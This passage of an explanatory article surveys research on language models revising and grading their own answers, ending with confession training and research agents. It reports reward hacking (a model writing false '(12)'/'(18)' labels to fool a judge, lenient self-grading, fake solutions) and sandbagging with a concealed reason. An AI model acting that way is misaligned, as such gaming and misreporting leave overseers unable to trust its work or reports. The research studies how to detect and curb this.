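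Jiang and colleagues looked for a cause, but neither a model's confidence in its first answer, measured by token probability, nor the popularity of the people and things in a question predicted how much the model improved. Making the model generate 25 answers and discarding those it had already tried helped on every kind of task, which suggests that repetition was part of the problem. The models still remained below the estimated ceiling.

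This experiment stopped revising an answer once it was right, so it couldn't detect cases where revision would have made a right answer wrong. Its results are therefore close to a best case for revision, yet many errors remained.

### What happens over many rounds

Some systems repeat the cycle of feedback and revision many times. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, studied a version in which the model scores its own text and keeps a revision only if the score rises. They measured

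bias = average of (model's score − true score),

so a positive bias means that the model overrates its text. For translations, the scores ran from −25, for more than five serious errors, to 0, for a perfect translation. A graduate student rated samples of translations from Yoruba to English before and after ten rounds.

| Model | Bias at the start | Bias after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.06 | 14.6 |
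| Gemini | 9.62 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 19.6 | 21.9 |

The human ratings showed no measurable improvement in any of the three models. In one example, a speaker has four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic. GPT-4 translated this as four rats that had developed diabetes. Both GPT-4 and the human rater scored the translation −11. After two revisions, GPT-4 had changed little except "at this point" to "presently" and "added" to "elaborated". It now gave the translation a perfect score, while the human score was still −11.

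Xu and colleagues describe this as an amplification of self-bias, but the selection rule would raise the measured bias even if the model graded its own text no more favourably than anyone else's. Any grader makes random errors, and a revision is more likely to be kept if the grader happens to overrate it, so these overestimates accumulate as the process repeats. The measured bias also rose when the researchers had Llama 2 7B pick the best of several translations, from 8.75 with one translation to choose from to 20.9 with 32.

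Some of the effect may come from style. GPT-4 and Gemini rated another system's translations too harshly, but their bias rose after they paraphrased those translations. Revision also made the text more fluent, according to an automatic measure, which could raise the model's rating without making the text more accurate.

Quality did rise over the rounds when the model received outside feedback from a program that had access to a correct translation and marked the location, type and severity of each error. The score of GPT-4's translation about the mice improved from −11 to −1, although the feedback did not include the right words. GPT-4 could evidently fix most of the errors once they were marked.

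### Tasks that suit revision

More recent work finds that unaided revision helps when the answer is easy to check. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five groups of models on tasks that included SAT, in which the model must set each variable to true or false so that a logical formula is true. Finding a solution can be hard, but checking one only requires going through the formula. The other tests in the table are BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions.

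Fixed and spoiled answers are given as shares of all questions, so the gain is the fixed share minus the spoiled share. The share of right answers that were spoiled, s in the formula, is calculated from the paper's figures.

| Model and test | First accuracy | Fixed | Spoiled | Share of right answers spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 17.9% | 0% | 0% | 93.6% |
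| Gemini 3 Pro, SAT | 97.0% | 3.0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, BBEH (open-ended) | 35.3% | 14.1% | 2.4% | 7% | 47.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH (multiple choice) | 35.0% | 12.8% | 13.3% | 38% | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, Humanity's Last Exam | 13.5% | 15.0% | 8.5% | 63% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 34.2% | 10.6% | 9.3% | 27% | 35.4% |

Gemini 3 Pro's result on SAT shows that even a very accurate model can gain from revision if it abandons none of its right answers. DeepSeek also gained on Humanity's Last Exam, even though it abandoned nearly two-thirds of its right answers. Many of those were probably guesses, and the second pass may have been more a fresh attempt than a check.

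None of these comparisons controlled for the amount of computation. The revised answer took two or three calls to the model instead of one, and Stav and colleagues didn't compare it with a majority vote over the same number of calls. The low spoil rate on SAT is good evidence that the model was actually checking its answers there, but the gains elsewhere could come partly from the extra computation.

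A model can also revise without judging its answer. In Codenames, a game in which players give one-word clues, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. Adding "Wait" could lower scores in a similar way, but Tsui's tests didn't measure this.

### Rewarding accurate self-grades

Most of the models in these experiments had no special training in grading their own work. Researchers can train models to do this with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), a model judges its own solutions to problems with known answers and earns a reward when its verdict is correct. *LaSeR* (2025) trains a model to solve problems and grade its own solutions together.

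It matters a great deal whether a model is rewarded for grading its answers accurately or for giving them high grades. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) examines training in which a model's grades of its own answers serve as the reward. Because the same network writes and grades the answers, it can earn more reward by grading more leniently. One remedy is to train the grader at the same time on examples with reliable verdicts, though according to the paper this doesn't fully prevent the problem.

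Mathematical proofs are harder to reward because they often have no final answer to check against a key. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a model that wrote a proof and assessed it in the same reply tended to call it correct even when a separately trained verifier easily found flaws. They trained that verifier on proofs that mathematicians had scored 1 (rigorous), 0.5 (minor gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier could get the score right while inventing faults, so another grader checked whether the faults it listed were real.

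The verifier then trained the proof writer. For a reply in the required format, the reward was

R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m,

where s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the writer's own score for it, and m is the quality of the written self-assessment. The table shows the highest reward possible in each case, with m equal to 1.

| Verifier's score | Writer's own score | Highest reward |
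|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Admitting a flaw always earns the model a higher reward than denying it, and fixing the flaw earns a higher reward still. The reward therefore encourages the model to look for faults before it finishes.

Shao and colleagues tested the trained model on 31 problems from the 2024 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad. It revised each proof until it gave the proof full marks or had made eight attempts. Average quality rose with the number of attempts, and the proofs it scored highest were better than its average proof. However, the quality scores came from the verifier, which the proof writer had learned to agree with.

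Human marking of other contests gives stronger evidence. With far more computation, the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest. It started with 64 proofs per problem, assessed each one 64 times and refined the best for up to 16 rounds. When it didn't fully solve a problem, it could usually identify the real faults in its proof. This is good evidence that training can make self-grades useful, but the paper doesn't compare the model with one trained without the reward for self-assessment, so the size of that reward's contribution is unknown.

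### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a reward for reporting failures instead of fixing them. After GPT-5 Thinking answered, it was instructed in a system message to list the instructions it should have followed, say whether it had followed each one, and mention any uncertainties. A separate reward model scored this confession for honesty. The score had no effect on the reward for the answer, so admitting a failure did not reduce that reward.

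One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to fool a weak judge by writing "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever its real length. The same judge scored the confessions, but they still became more accurate during training and eventually disclosed nearly all of the model's failures.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty is the easiest way for a model to earn the reward for its confession. A model may have only a 10% chance of solving a hard programming task but a 50% chance of fooling the judge with a fake solution, so cheating is more likely to earn the reward for the task. In its confession, the model can simply show how it cheated, and the judge can verify this more easily than it could find the fault unaided.

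The argument works less well for a confession that reports no problem. To verify that, the judge has to check the whole answer, which is as hard as it would be without the confession. The argument also assumes that the model knows what it did wrong. OpenAI found that when confessions failed, the instructions were usually ambiguous or the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. Training for honesty can get a model to admit a shortcut it knows it took, but can't get it to flag a false claim that it believes.

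Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions without confessing in 4.4% of cases on average. As OpenAI defines it, this figure depends on both how often the model broke its instructions and how often it confessed. If the model broke them in half of all cases, it would have failed to confess to about 9% of those violations. If it broke them in a tenth of cases, it would have failed to confess to 44%.

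In a later comparison, Barak and colleagues found that training made the model more likely to mark an instruction as failed when it had misbehaved, and made little difference when it hadn't. One exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, where the model often admitted to giving wrong answers but not to its reason for doing so.

Confessions are a form of same-context grading. Barak and colleagues suggest this could be an advantage, because the model still has access to the internal activations from when it wrote the answer. They haven't tested whether a model reports more accurately on its own work than on another model's. The code-rating experiments give a reason to doubt that it does, since models were more lenient in the original conversation, but those models hadn't received a separate reward for honesty.

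### Tests and proof checkers

Huang and colleagues objected that the early studies used an answer key to decide when to stop, which is unrealistic for a question whose answer nobody knows. Outside checks can provide a reliable signal without an answer key. A programmer may have tests before anyone has written the program, and a proof checker can examine every step of a formal proof without a correct proof to compare it with. If such a check catches every error and the developer leaves approved answers alone, the gain is again w × f. The model with 90% accuracy would gain five points by fixing half of its errors, and it couldn't lose any.

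In practice, tests and proof checkers can miss errors. A program can pass its tests and still fail on a case they don't cover, and a proof checker doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the question someone meant to ask. If the model writes the tests itself, it may build the same misunderstanding into both the program and the tests. This may be one reason the command-line agents that checked their own solutions, often by running tests, approved so many wrong ones.

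MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes an experiment by Kirgis and colleagues in which AI agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents handled all the engineering on their own but made almost no progress on the research questions. The original researchers scored the resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

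Kirgis and colleagues say the agents failed partly because they were poor judges of what would be good enough to publish, and partly because they struggled to abandon unpromising approaches. An agent can check whether its code works by running it, but no program could have shown these agents that their results weren't worth publishing.
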